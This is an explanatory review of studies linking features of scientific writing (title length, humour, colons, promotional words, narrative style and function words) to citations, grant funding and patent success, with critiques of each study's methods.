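Suppose that 1,000 papers have short titles and 1,000 have long ones. Of the short-titled papers, 980 have 5 citations each and 20 have 200. Of the long-titled papers, 980 have 10 citations each and 20 have 100. Someone who looks only at the 40 most cited papers will find that those with short titles have twice as many citations. But across all 2,000 papers, a typical short-titled paper has half as many citations as a typical long-titled one, and the short-titled papers also have a lower average (8.9 against 11.8).

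Sienkiewicz and Altmann found a similar pattern in 4.3 million papers. Among the most cited papers, longer titles went with more citations in only 27.7 per cent of journals, compared with 56.2 per cent for typical papers and 71.4 per cent for the least cited. They suggest that citations vary more among papers with short titles, with some cited very often and others very little.

Sienkiewicz and Altmann point out that authors can't do much with this, because they would need to know in advance that their paper will be among the most cited. The size of the link also varies greatly by journal. For typical papers, a title one standard deviation longer was associated with almost 40 per cent more citations in the *Lancet* but less than 4 per cent more in *Nature*.

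In most samples that include ordinary papers, longer titles go with slightly more citations. Kousha and Thelwall's 2022 review lists a correlation of 0.142 for 1.3 million articles from 2012, but that figure pools disciplines with different title lengths and citation rates. Within broad areas, Didegah and Thelwall found correlations of only 0.021 in biology and biochemistry and 0.014 in the social sciences, and none in chemistry. *Astrophysics Wrapped 2025* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.051 for astrophysics preprints posted in 2025, which had had little time to be cited.

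The direction of the link between title length and citations also depends on the field. Van Wesel, Wyatt and ten Haaf (2013), in *What a difference a colon makes*, studied articles published from 1996 to 2005 in leading journals in three fields. They compared articles from the same journal and year and adjusted for the numbers of authors, references and pages. Each extra word in the title was associated with about 2 per cent fewer citations in sociology and 3 per cent fewer in applied physics, but 2 per cent more in general medicine. The physics result mostly reflects one journal, *Applied Physics Letters*, which supplied 94 per cent of the physics articles.

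John Hudson, an economist at the University of Bath, found the opposite for medicine among papers that universities submitted to the UK's 2014 research assessment. Longer titles went with fewer citations, particularly in clinical medicine, biology and physics, according to Times Higher Education's *Long research titles ‘have lower impact’*. Universities chose these papers as their best work, so the sample may have some of the same bias as a sample of highly cited papers.

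### Comparing papers by the same authors

Good researchers may simply prefer short titles. In *Title length*, Bramoullé and Ductor (2018) tested this in economics by comparing papers by the same people. They collected 580,055 articles from 1970 to 2011, and citation counts for the 161,699 in 117 established journals. Titles averaged 78 characters overall and 60 in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal in the field. The titles of that journal's 20 most cited articles averaged 52 characters.

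Bramoullé and Ductor treated every distinct set of authors as a team, so someone who has published alone, with one colleague and with two colleagues belongs to three teams. They used only how far each paper's title length and log citations were from its team's averages. Suppose one team's two papers have titles of 40 and 60 characters and 30 citations each, while another's have titles of 90 and 110 characters and 10 citations each. Shorter titles go with more citations across the four papers, but the method finds no link because both papers in each team have the same number of citations.

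The comparison removes the influence of anything constant across a team's papers, such as the authors' ability, their native language or a habit of writing short titles. Teams with only one paper had to be excluded, which cut the sample to 87,728 articles. Bramoullé and Ductor also adjusted for journal, year, field and number of pages, and for the authors' past output and specialisation, because a team's standing can change over time.

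Longer titles were still associated with fewer citations. In this smaller sample, each ten extra characters were associated with 1.3 per cent fewer citations before the team comparison and 1.4 per cent fewer after it and the other adjustments. The model predicts that two articles published by the same team in the *American Economic Review* in 2001, with titles of 39 and 122 characters, would have 15.3 and 13.6 citations respectively by 2013. The team comparison did explain about two thirds of the link between short titles and publication in better journals.

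Differences in ability between teams, if they stay constant, therefore can't explain why short titles go with more citations in economics. But a team's better ideas may suit shorter titles. Cobb and Douglas could call their 1928 paper "A Theory of Production", while a follow-up that applies the theory to one industry in one country needs a longer title to make clear what is new. The original would probably have attracted more citations under any title, even if the same people had written both.

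Bramoullé and Ductor tried to allow for this by scoring each article's novelty, based on how rarely its keywords had appeared together before. Adding the score to the model left the link unchanged. But articles with higher scores had slightly fewer citations, so the score probably doesn't capture the kind of originality that makes a paper influential. Bramoullé and Ductor accept that title length could be a sign of unmeasured quality, and that isolating its effect would require titles whose length varies independently of the content, as in an experiment.

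Findings conflict even within economics. A 2018 study of 302,048 articles by Guo and colleagues, listed in Kousha and Thelwall's review, found that shorter titles were associated with more citations until 2000 and longer titles were afterwards. Bramoullé and Ductor looked for such a change within journals and teams and found none.

### Humour, and self-citation as a gauge of importance

Humour is hard to score automatically, so studies of funny titles have used human raters and smaller samples. In 2008 Sagi and Yechiam rated the titles of more than 1,000 articles from two psychology journals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Funny Article Titles Garner More Citations?* reports that the articles with the most amusing titles had fewer citations. Scientific American's *A Few Funny Things about Citations* suggests this may be because funny titles describe the research less well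 and make papers harder to find in databases. Another possible reason is that authors save funny titles for minor papers.

Heard, Cull and White (2023), in *If this title is funny, will you cite me?*, tried to separate these explanations. They asked ten people to score the titles of 2,439 papers, published in nine ecology and evolution journals in 2000 and 2001, from 0 (completely serious) to 6 (extremely funny). The scorers judged how funny the authors were trying to be. Their agreement was fairly low, and only one title, "Nice Snake, Shame About the Legs", got a score above zero from all ten. Heard and colleagues then counted citations for 414 titles in which someone had seen humour or a cultural reference, and for 650 others.

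Heard and colleagues gauged a paper's importance by its self-citations, meaning citations from later papers that share at least one author. They reason that self-citations depend only on a paper's content, because authors don't need a title to draw their attention to their own work, whereas citations from other people also depend on the title. If funny titles go with fewer self-citations, the papers were probably less important to begin with.

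Total citations fell by 4 per cent for each extra point of humour. Self-citations fell much more steeply and were 82 per cent lower for the funniest titles than for the most serious. The ratio of total citations to self-citations rose by 23 per cent per point, so Heard and colleagues concluded that funny titles attract readers.

The 23 per cent gain is probably too high, because it comes from calculations that consider humour alone. In fuller models that also account for article type and other features of the title, an extra point of humour goes with 9 per cent fewer total citations and 14 per cent fewer self-citations, which implies a corrected gain of only about 6 per cent.

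Article type may explain part of the gap. Forum and journal-club pieces had the funniest titles. In the fuller models, research articles had 1.7 times as many total citations as these pieces but 3.1 times as many self-citations. Forum and journal-club pieces therefore have a higher ratio of total citations to self-citations than research articles, whatever their titles. However, Heard and colleagues report very similar results for research articles alone.

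Self-citation is also a questionable measure of a paper's importance, because it depends on how much the authors go on to publish and whether they stay with the topic. Suppose a paper with a serious title has 100 citations, including 10 self-citations, and one with a funny title has 80, including 5. The ratios of total citations to self-citations are 10 and 16, so the funny title appears to have raised citations by 60 per cent. But the second paper may have been a side project that its authors never returned to, and just as important to everyone else. In that case, the funny title may have reduced its citations.

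*Funny paper titles may be worth it* (2022), a post on an economics blog, questions dividing by self-citations and proposes a regression that predicts citations by other people from both humour and self-citations. This would be an improvement, since dividing assumes that a paper twice as important has twice as many self-citations. It still wouldn't help if self-citations mainly reflect the authors' later work.

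The very small p-values that Heard and colleagues report are unreliable because their models greatly understate the uncertainty. The models assume that citation counts vary only as much as random events at a fixed rate would. Under that assumption, most papers with an expected count of 111, the sample average, would have between 90 and 132 citations. The actual counts ran from zero to more than 2,300, and the features in the models explain only a little of that spread. The data are compatible with a small gain from humour, a small loss or no effect.

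Papers with cultural references in their titles had more citations in total but fewer self-citations. A single famous paper can distort such comparisons. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), whose title echoes a Beatles song, introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. *"All You Need" is Not All You Need for a Paper Title* (Alyakin, 2025) counted 717 preprints with "All You Need" in their titles, 200 of them from 2025. The average citation count of these preprints would depend heavily on the original, which is cited because of the transformer.

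### Colons, questions, names and acronyms

Fox and Burns (2015), in *The relationship between manuscript title structure and success*, had data on rejected manuscripts as well as published papers, which most title studies lack. They followed 6,257 manuscripts submitted to the journal *Functional Ecology* from 2004 to 2013, and separately analysed citations to 2,435 papers the journal published from 1987 to 2011. The table compares their citation results with those from the fuller models of Heard and colleagues.

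| Title feature | Total citations, Heard and colleagues | Self-citations, Heard and colleagues | Citations, Fox and Burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon or subtitle | 52% more | 13% more | no link |
| Question | 4% more | no significant link | no link |
| States the result | 18% more | no clear link | not tested |
| Country or region | 9% more | 28% more | not tested |
| Acronym | 41% fewer | no link | not tested |
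| Genus or species name | 32% fewer | slightly more | 6.5 fewer per paper |
| Humour | 9% fewer per point | 14% fewer per point | no link |

The large difference for colons may come from the journals. Heard and colleagues pooled nine journals without adjusting for which one a paper appeared in, whereas Fox and Burns studied only one. Van Wesel and colleagues found that medical articles with colons in their titles had 29 per cent fewer citations, but the difference was not significant after they adjusted for journal and year. With the same adjustment, articles with colons had 10 per cent more citations in applied physics, and there was no significant difference in sociology.

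Subtitles may instead help a paper before publication. Manuscripts with subtitles were slightly more likely to get past the editors of *Functional Ecology*, both before and after peer review, but Fox and Burns could not tell whether the subtitles themselves were the cause.

Older results on colons in titles may not apply to new papers. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports that, in 1.8 million engineering articles, the share of titles with a colon has risen 24 per cent above its earlier trend, while title length has stayed on trend. If colons used to be more common among certain kinds of authors or papers, a colon is now a weaker sign of those authors or papers.

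Studies disagree on whether papers with **question titles** are cited more. Kousha and Thelwall's review lists a computer science study in which papers with question titles had 16 per cent more citations, and an economics study in which a question mark was associated with 1.64 extra citations. Hudson found fewer citations for question titles in the UK assessment data. Fox and Burns report that in Jamali and Nikzad's 2011 study of 2,172 articles from six PLoS journals, articles with question titles had more downloads but fewer citations.

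A title that asks a question may attract readers who then find nothing they need to cite, and it usually doesn't reveal the result. *Do Papers with Titles Ending in a Question Mark* (2026) examined 35 papers whose titles asked a yes-or-no question. The likely answer was "no" in 14, "maybe" in 10 and "yes" in 9, so readers could not have guessed the finding from the title.

There is little evidence that **titles that state the result** attract more citations. In a 2012 study of 423 biomedical articles, Paiva and colleagues reported that articles with short titles describing the results were cited more. Heard and colleagues also found an advantage, but it disappeared when they analysed only research articles.

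The 41 per cent deficit for **acronyms** probably rests on very few papers. In the kind of model that Heard and colleagues used, the standard error for a rare feature depends almost entirely on the total citations of the papers with that feature. The reported error of 0.052 implies about 370 citations, or roughly six papers at 41 per cent below the sample average. In a small medical study by Jacques and Sebire, by contrast, highly cited articles more often had acronyms in their titles. Many large clinical trials go by an acronym, so in medicine an acronym may just indicate a large trial.

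**Place names** in titles were associated with slightly more citations in ecology but with fewer in several medical studies. Heard and colleagues attribute the ecology result to the importance of the papers, since those with place names in their titles also had more self-citations.

The most consistent finding is that papers with a **genus or species name** in the title had fewer citations. This held in both ecology studies, and Heard and colleagues cite two others with the same result. At *Functional Ecology*, such manuscripts were also much less likely to go out for review, but those that were reviewed did no worse than others.

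The two teams disagree about the cause. Heard and colleagues suspect that readers see a Latin name in a title and wrongly assume that the paper is too narrow for them. Their reason is that researchers cite their own papers with Latin names in the title at least as often as their other papers. They suggest that authors consider leaving the names out. Fox and Burns suspect that the papers really are narrower. Self-citations don't show which team is right, because a specialist in one beetle will keep citing their earlier work on it even if few other people need that work. If Fox and Burns are right, removing the beetle's name from the title would bring the paper few extra citations.

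## Large text studies of positive and promotional wording

Promotional language means words that praise the work, such as "novel", "unique" or "crucial". The main studies agree that papers with more of it have more citations, often around 10 per cent more, whereas studies of readability and titles disagree about the direction of the link with citations. It is less clear whether promotional words attract the extra citations or authors use them more when they have a stronger result.

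### Counting promotional words

Most recent studies use the same list of 139 adjectives. The list comes from *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022), which examined the abstracts of 901,717 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1985 and 2020. A program found 1,888 adjectives that were significantly more or less frequent in 2020 than in 1985. After removing technical adjectives, a linguist and a biomedical researcher separately read samples of the remaining words in context.

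The two readers called a use promotional if they could delete the word, or replace it with a neutral one, without changing the information in the sentence. A word went on the list if more than 30 per cent of its uses were promotional. The readers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

A text's score is the percentage of its words that are on the list. The list includes some negative words, such as "dire", "alarming" and "unmet", because they promote research by making the problem it addresses seem worse.

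The 30 per cent threshold means that most uses of a listed word can be plain description. Virologists wrote about the "novel coronavirus" in 2020, and physicists write about "critical temperatures", "massive stars" and the "top quark". These phrases raise a paper's score without praising the paper, so the score partly reflects the topic. "Significant" is also on the list, but *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023) points out that in journal abstracts the word mostly refers to statistical significance. The paper adds that the list ignores differences in strength, so "novel" counts as much as "revolutionary".

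The list also leaves out some hype, such as "excellent", although the 2022 paper gives "an excellent track record" as an example of promotional use. It was probably left out because only words whose frequency had changed could qualify.

In *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026) tested how well the list suits patent applications using Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when the listed words tend to appear in the same documents. Alpha was 0.18 for the full list but rose to 0.60 without "first", "key", "top" and "quality", which patents use in phrases such as "first embodiment" and "private key". In grant proposals, the full list has an alpha of 0.53 to 0.63.

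Unlike a word list, a language model can take each word's context into account. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) uses language models to extract promotional language from the introductions of papers. *Hype or not?* (2025) studies how to detect such language automatically in biomedical research, and acknowledges that someone could use the findings to add hype instead of removing it.

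### Citations, views and media mentions

Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, applied the 139-word list to 136,615 abstracts from 1991 to 2023. Of these, 84,603 came from *PNAS*, 26,870 from *Nature* and 25,142 from *Science*. The average abstract had 180 words, of which about one and a half (0.86 per cent) were promotional.

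The table shows the differences associated with one extra percentage point of promotional words, or about two more words per abstract. The controls are journal, year, broad field, abstract length, number of authors, number of institutions per author and overall positivity of the text. Views are clicks and saves on Web of Science. The figures for online mentions cover 64,693 of the papers.

| Outcome | Without controls | With controls |
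|---|---|---|
| Citations per year | 14% more | 9% more |
| Views in the past 180 days | 37% more | 16% more |
| Views per year since 2013 | 37% more | 14% more |
| Mentions on Twitter | 12% more | 4% more |
| All online mentions | 11% more | 5% more |

With controls, papers with more promotional language also had a slightly higher Altmetric score, which summarises attention outside academia.

These differences are modest. The standard deviation of the promotional score is 0.83 points, so an abstract one standard deviation above average had about 7 per cent more citations, which is within the range found for longer abstracts. This difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, using the conversion from the earlier table of effect sizes. A guess that the more promotional of two papers had more citations would be right about 52 per cent of the time.

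Using the 14 per cent estimate, Stavrova and colleagues calculate that two extra promotional words correspond to 33.6 more citations for a paper cited 15 times a year over 16 years. The estimate with controls gives about 22. Both figures assume that the words themselves cause the difference.

The control for field is weak. The researchers sorted papers into 20 fields but then merged these into three areas. One area, "formal and natural sciences", holds 105,177 of the papers and includes both mathematics and biology. Stavrova and colleagues suggest that future studies use field-normalised citations, which would solve much of this problem.

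Because the analysis controls for the journal, the 9 per cent figure also leaves out any citations gained by getting into a better one. Papers in *Nature* and *Science* had about three times as many citations as otherwise similar papers in *PNAS*.

### Positive framing and the gender of authors

In *Gender differences in how scientists present the importance of their research*, Lerchenmueller, Sorenson and Jena (2019) searched the titles and abstracts of 101,720 clinical articles and 6.2 million life science articles from 2002 to 2017. They used a shorter list of 25 positive words, including "novel", "promising" and "excellent". About 12 per cent of articles in each group contained at least one of these words.

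Clinical articles with a positive word had 9.4 per cent more citations than others, after controls that included the journal, year, number of authors and how common positive words were in the article's research area. The difference depended on the journal:

| Articles | Journals with impact factor above 10 | Other journals |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 13.0% more citations | 3.3% more (not significant) |
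| All life sciences | 12.0% more citations | 5.7% more |

The differences roughly doubled when Lerchenmueller and colleagues used a different type of regression and a second source of citation data, so the direction of the differences seems more reliable than their size.

Some of the 25 words describe results rather than the authors' opinion of them. Almost half of the uses of "excellent" and "prominent" in structured abstracts were in the results section. "Supportive" often belongs to "supportive care", a kind of treatment. A clinician who reports an "excellent" response to a drug may just mean that the drug worked, and others may cite the article because of that result.

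Among clinical articles, 10.9 per cent of those with women as both first and last authors contained at least one positive word, compared with 12.2 per cent of the rest. The gap was wider in journals with an impact factor above 10 (10.7 against 12.9 per cent) and was not significant in other clinical journals. The broader life science sample showed no significant gap overall.

Stavrova and colleagues found that abstracts with a female first author had 6 per cent less promotional language than those with a male first author, with no difference by the last author's gender. An extra point of promotional language was associated with about 8 per cent more citations for papers with a male first author and 6 per cent more for those with a female first author. That difference was statistically significant only when the analysis included the controls.

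Promotional wording can explain very little of the citation gap between men and women. Papers with a female first author had 19 per cent fewer citations per year, but their promotional scores were only 0.055 points lower. Even if promotional words caused all of the 9 per cent difference in citations per point, the lower scores would account for a gap of about 0.5 per cent.

### Grant proposals

Studies of published papers cannot show how wording affects whether a paper is accepted, because they lack the rejected manuscripts. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, studied grant proposals, both funded and rejected. They had 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 from one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation.

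At the Danish foundation, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46 per cent higher odds of funding. The predicted chance of success rose from 11 per cent for the least promotional proposals to 21 per cent for the most promotional. These estimates control for the applicant's age, gender, earlier grants, publications and citations, and for features of the proposal such as length and readability. The American proposals showed a similar pattern.

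In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied 11,535 biomedical proposals and found that those with more promotional language had higher odds of being funded, by 47 per cent at the Danish foundation and 51 per cent at the NIH. This adds little independent evidence, because much the same team had already studied proposals to the same funders. Promotional words made up 1.2 per cent of the words in the youngest applicants' proposals, compared with 0.8 per cent for the oldest, and people asking for the most money used more of them than people asking for the least.

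Proposals with more promotional language also scored higher on one measure of innovation. Peng and colleagues scored 11,550 of the Danish proposals on how unusual the combinations of earlier work in their reference lists were. Each extra point of promotional language was associated with a score 1.4 points higher, and the median score was 8. Part of this link may come from the list of words counted as promotional, which includes "interdisciplinary", "multidisciplinary" and "diverse". A proposal that combines distant fields will probably use such words and have an unusual reference list, even if its language isn't otherwise promotional.

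It is less certain that promotional proposals led to more cited work. Many of the resulting papers were too recent to have collected citations, so Peng and colleagues used the impact factors of the journals that published them. A funded proposal with 2 per cent promotional words had a predicted average impact factor of 8.6, compared with 6.9 for one with 1 per cent. Each extra percentage point of promotional words was also associated with about one more publication. But people who wrote promotional proposals probably also wrote promotional papers, and that wording may have helped the papers get into higher-impact journals.

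### Attention or stronger results

Adding "unprecedented" to an ordinary abstract could gain citations if promotional words attract readers, but not if authors save such words for their best results. Both explanations could be partly true, and the available evidence is relevant to both.

The strongest evidence that promotional wording reflects substance comes from funded grants. Peng and colleagues found that the grants with more promotional wording led to better results, at least as measured by journal impact factors. If the wording only misled reviewers, these grants should have led to worse results, because some weak proposals would have won funding through their wording, while plainly written ones would have needed stronger ideas.

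Positive words were more strongly linked to citations in high-impact clinical journals, which fits the same explanation. Leading journals probably do more to remove exaggerated claims, so when a paper in one still calls its finding "novel", the finding is more likely to be new. However, readers may also just find such claims more believable in a famous journal.

With controls, promotional language was linked to a 9 per cent increase in citations and a 14 to 16 per cent increase in views. The stronger link with views is some evidence that promotional language attracts attention. If the extra readers cited papers as often as other readers, citations would rise as much as views, so some of them may have found nothing to cite. But better results could also attract extra views, so the comparison doesn't establish that the language was the cause.

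The grant data offer weak evidence that wording matters separately from novelty. At the Danish foundation, promotional language predicted funding but the novelty score did not, so novelty as the score measured it can't alone explain the link between promotional language and funding. Promotional language could still have marked other strengths, such as promising early data.

Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "unique" with "specific", and had a language model rate how positive the text was. When they replaced all the promotional words, the rating fell for about nine in ten of the American proposals. This mainly confirms that the words are positive. No reviewer read the altered proposals, so the test doesn't show whether using the words helps a proposal get funded.

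None of these studies directly measures the strength of the results. Stavrova and colleagues accept that papers with more promotional language may use better methods or report more important findings, and they call for experiments. The 9 per cent figure therefore probably overestimates what two extra promotional words would gain a paper within the same journal. It also applies only to the usual range of wording. An abstract with more than about six promotional words in 180 is three standard deviations above the average.

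### When promotion backfires

Promotional language in patent applications is associated with failure. Zhao and colleagues studied 2,748,927 US applications from 2010 to 2023, of which 68.5 per cent succeeded. Applications with the fewest promotional words were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be granted than similar applications in the fifth with the most. They were also 5.9 points more likely to be transferred to a new owner, a rough sign of market value. Among rejected applications that went to appeal, those with the fewest promotional words were 5.3 points more likely to win.

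The contrast may arise because grant reviewers and patent examiners do different jobs. The NIH asks reviewers to score proposals on "significance" and "innovation", so an applicant who uses similar words is addressing the criteria. A patent examiner has to compare specific claims with earlier inventions, and calling a hinge "revolutionary" doesn't help with that. The word may also make the examiner suspect that the applicant is hiding a routine improvement.

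The evidence about examiners partly supports this explanation. The least experienced examiners penalised promotional language most, while the most experienced were slightly more likely to grant applications with more of it. Because an invention's quality does not depend on who examines it, this pattern suggests that the wording itself affects some decisions. The pattern could also arise if novices receive different kinds of applications, although the model controls for the technical area and many other features.

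However, patents with promotional applications were also less likely to change owners, which examiners don't decide. This suggests that hype is also a sign of a less valuable invention or a less skilled drafter. Experienced patent attorneys may avoid words such as "essential" because such words could later be read as limiting what the patent covers. Zhao and colleagues controlled for how many applications an attorney had handled, but that is a rough measure of skill.

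They argue instead that promotional language is a sign of better inventions, which examiners wrongly reject. Applications with more of it combined technologies in more unusual ways, and those that became patents were cited more by later patents. But the differences were tiny. One extra percentage point of promotional language, a large difference for a patent, was associated with ranking 0.37 percentile points higher for novelty and 1.45 points higher for citations over three years.

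The citation result may also come from collider bias. Only granted patents have citation data, and a promotional application may need a better invention to be granted.

The penalty also varied by field. Promotional language was associated with a slightly higher chance of success in electricity, a field that includes electronics and communications and accounts for 28.5 per cent of applications. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such language helps examiners recognise what is new in a fast-moving field. If so, promotion may be less useful, and more harmful, the more easily readers can judge novelty and check the claims for themselves.

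### Rising use and fading effects

Promotional language has become more common. Among abstracts of funded NIH projects, the share with at least one of 139 promotional words rose from 72 per cent in 1985 to 97 per cent in 2020. By 2020, "novel" appeared in 36 per cent of these abstracts. In 2.4 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research, 133 of the 139 words became more frequent over the same period. Lerchenmueller and colleagues found a similar rise in high-impact clinical journals, where the share of articles with a positive word rose from 9.0 per cent in 2002 to 16.9 per cent in 2017.

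These figures may somewhat exaggerate the overall growth of promotional language, because the list included only words whose use had changed. But words whose use had fallen also qualified, and 130 of the 139 words became more common in the grant abstracts.

Funders may have encouraged the trend. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, examined the NIH's funding announcements, and a 2023 paper by Millar and colleagues reports that 138 of the 139 words appear there. The wording of the announcements, the grant abstracts and the resulting papers tends to change together. Applicants may copy wording from the announcements and later reuse their proposals when they write up the results.

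Rangarajan and Krishnan found a more recent increase in machine learning, where promotional words in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024, an increase of about 50 per cent. Some of the rise may be technical, since the list includes "robust", "efficient" and "scalable", which often describe measurable properties of an algorithm. Promotional language rose more slowly in preprints outside machine learning, and the gap widened after 2022, when AI writing tools became widely available. These tools may also have changed what readers can infer about a paper from such words.

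A word may lose its force through overuse, which linguists call semantic bleaching. The Scientist quotes Christiaan Vinkers, who co-wrote a 2015 study of positive words in medical abstracts: "If everything is 'robust' and 'novel,' then there is no distinction." Millar and colleagues think bleaching is happening to "novel" and "critical", which increasingly seem to mean just "new" and "important".

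Stavrova and colleagues found direct evidence that the link between promotional language and citations weakened, by about 0.4 per cent per year of publication. If the 9 per cent difference applies to a paper from 2007, roughly the middle of the period, this implies a difference of about 16 per cent for papers from 1991 but only 2 per cent for those from 2023. The last figure is very uncertain, because the newest papers had been out for only a few months. The link between promotional language and mentions on Twitter and elsewhere online grew stronger. Stavrova and colleagues suggest that researchers have become more sceptical of hype than the public has.

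The decline could happen whether the words attract attention or reflect stronger results. Readers may have stopped responding to the words, or authors may now use them for ordinary results too.

Even if promotional words still attract readers, they may draw those readers away from other papers. Suppose ten papers report similar results and a researcher has time to read three. The researcher may choose a paper because its result is described as "unprecedented", but if all ten use the word, none has an advantage. An author who then leaves it out might still lose readers, so hype can remain common even after it has stopped helping anyone.

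Authors can also switch to newer words. Between 1985 and 2020, "important" and "major" became less common in NIH grant abstracts, while "transformative", "actionable" and "impactful", none of which appeared in 1985, came into use.

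## Studies of storytelling and clarity

Word and syllable counts can't measure whether an abstract tells a story or whether its argument is easy to follow, so some researchers have asked people to judge the writing, and others have tried to separate style from content statistically. Most found that papers with clearer or more story-like writing were cited more, but the links are mostly small among papers from similar journals.

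### Narrativity in climate science

Narrativity is how much a text reads like a story, with a setting, connected events and an appeal to the reader. Here are a plain and a more narrative version of the opening sentence of an invented abstract.

> Over twenty years, kelp cover at forty sites off Tasmania fell by a third and mean summer sea temperature rose by one degree.

> Twenty years after we first mapped the kelp at forty sites off Tasmania, we went back and found that the summer sea had warmed by one degree and a third of the kelp was gone.

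The second version adds a narrator and a sequence of events. Its shorter words also give it a higher Flesch Reading Ease score (67 versus 55), but splitting the first version into two sentences would raise that version's score almost as much without making it a story.

Hillier, Kelly and Klinger (2016), in *Narrative Style Influences Citation Frequency in Climate Change Science*, tested whether papers with more narrative abstracts are cited more. They collected 732 abstracts from 2009 and 2010 in 19 journals that had published many papers on climate change. They used a crowdsourcing site to pay 155 people in English-speaking countries to answer six questions about the abstracts. Seven people judged each abstract. The table shows how each feature was related to citations, with rank correlations where Hillier and colleagues reported them.

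| Feature | What the readers looked for | Link with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A specific place or time | not significant |
| Narrator | Words such as "I", "we" and "our" | not significant |
| Sensory language | Words that appeal to the senses or emotions | 0.14 |
| Conjunctions | Words that signal cause, contrast or order in time | 0.21 |
| Connectivity | Words that link a sentence to the one before | 0.17 |
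| Appeal | A plea to the reader or a recommendation | positive (p = 0.004) |

Hillier and colleagues combined the six features into one index, which explained 5 per cent of the variation in log citations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. This is high for this literature, but much of it probably reflects differences between journals. The journal alone explained 43 per cent of the variation, and abstracts in journals with higher impact factors tended to be more narrative, with a correlation of about 0.79 between the journal averages.

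The final statistical model included narrativity, impact factor, year and number of authors, and explained 41 per cent of the variation. Impact factor alone explained 37 per cent and year alone explained 5 per cent, so narrativity can't have added much. Hillier and colleagues chose the model using a rule that would keep a feature that explained as little as 0.3 per cent of the remaining variation.

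Narrative writing may help a paper get into a better journal, in which case it would account for some of the extra citations that papers in those journals receive. Hillier and colleagues suggest other explanations for the more narrative style of papers in leading journals, such as editorial policies or the need for *Nature* and *Science* to reach readers in many fields. *Popular Science* illustrated their finding with two opening sentences, a dense one from the *Journal of Environmental Management* and a clear one from *Science*. Like the study, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of style from that of the journal, because papers in *Science* are cited often however they begin.

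The scoring may also favour leading journals. Hillier and colleagues divided the counts of sensory words, conjunctions and links by the length of the abstract. If a journal's word limit makes authors cut detail but keep most of their linking words, its abstracts will score as more narrative.

The results for individual features are not stable. *Is There a Role for Narrative Attributes in Scientific Literature?* (Hillier, 2016), an earlier master's thesis on the same six features, reported fewer citations for abstracts with a first-person narrator and the most citations for abstracts with a moderate number of conjunctions. In the published paper, the narrator made no significant difference, and conjunctions had the strongest correlation with citations of the six features.

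An author can also raise a narrativity score by overstating a result. If the invented abstract said that a third of the kelp had disappeared "because" the sea had warmed, the added conjunction would raise its score, but its data don't support that causal claim.

### Checklists of good writing

Freeling, Doubleday and Connell (2019), in *How can we boost the impact of publications?*, scored articles on a checklist of writing features and found that those with better scores had more citations. Highly cited articles more often gave a setting, linked their ideas, and used the first person and the same terms throughout. They also had fewer acronyms and fewer long strings of nouns. The sample was small, and Plantae's *How can we boost the impact of publications?* points out that good writing is very hard to quantify.

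Hohmann and Connell made a larger comparison in 2025, of the 500 most cited and the 500 least cited articles in biodiversity conservation. Bas reports in *Scientific writing in health and medicine is more direct and attention-grabbing* that the highly cited articles tended to have broad titles, persuasive language and clear explanations of why the research mattered. Comparing extreme groups exaggerates the link across ordinary papers. A broad title may also reflect a broad topic. A global review of extinction risk has more potential readers than a survey of one lizard species, and its importance is easier to explain.

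Nooshin Warren and colleagues found that 255 marketing professors had more trouble understanding papers with abstract, technical and passive prose, according to Lab Manager's *Three Ways to Improve Scholarly Writing to Get More Citations*. Among 1,640 articles, those with more of this kind of prose had fewer citations. The professors were specialists, so unclear writing can put off a paper's main audience as well as outsiders.

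Engaging writing can also introduce unwanted value judgements. Ecologists writing for the University of Michigan criticise conservation papers that cast animals as heroes and villains, such as those describing wild pigs as pests that "devastate" their surroundings and prey on "vulnerable" species. Such words would raise a paper's score for sensory language, one of the features that Hillier and colleagues linked to citations.

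### Separating style from content

Boghrati, Berger and Packard (2023), in *Style, content, and the success of ideas*, measured style by function words, such as "the", "we", "but" and "has", because they occur in writing on any subject and so depend little on the topic. For example, "We found that prices rose" and "The results showed a rise in prices" report the same finding with different function words.

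The researchers collected the full text of 28,774 articles published between 1990 and 2018 in leading journals in five social sciences. They first predicted each article's citations from its journal, year, length, numbers of authors and references, mix of 80 topics, and other features. A program had identified the topics from words that tend to occur together. The researchers then added the share of words in each of nine groups of function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, and measured how much the prediction improved.

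| Type of model | Variation explained without style | With style | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 20.8% | 21.7% | 0.9 points |
| Neural network | 20.9% | 23.4% | 2.5 points |

Boghrati and colleagues report that style accounts for 4 to 11 per cent of the explained variation in citations (0.9 of 21.7 percentage points at the low end and 2.5 of 23.4 at the high end). That is only about 1 to 2.5 per cent of all the variation in citations. If style explained the same share of the variation in log citations, the correlation would be about 0.10 to 0.16, and an article one standard deviation higher on the best combination of function words would have roughly 11 to 20 per cent more citations.

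Adding Flesch Reading Ease to the model barely changed the gain from style, so function words capture something the formula misses. But the size of the gain is uncertain. When Boghrati and colleagues added a measure of the authors' fame, the model without style explained only 10.0 per cent of the variation, about half as much as before, and style added 6.8 points. Adding a useful control should not cause such a drop, so these percentages probably depend heavily on which articles are in the sample.

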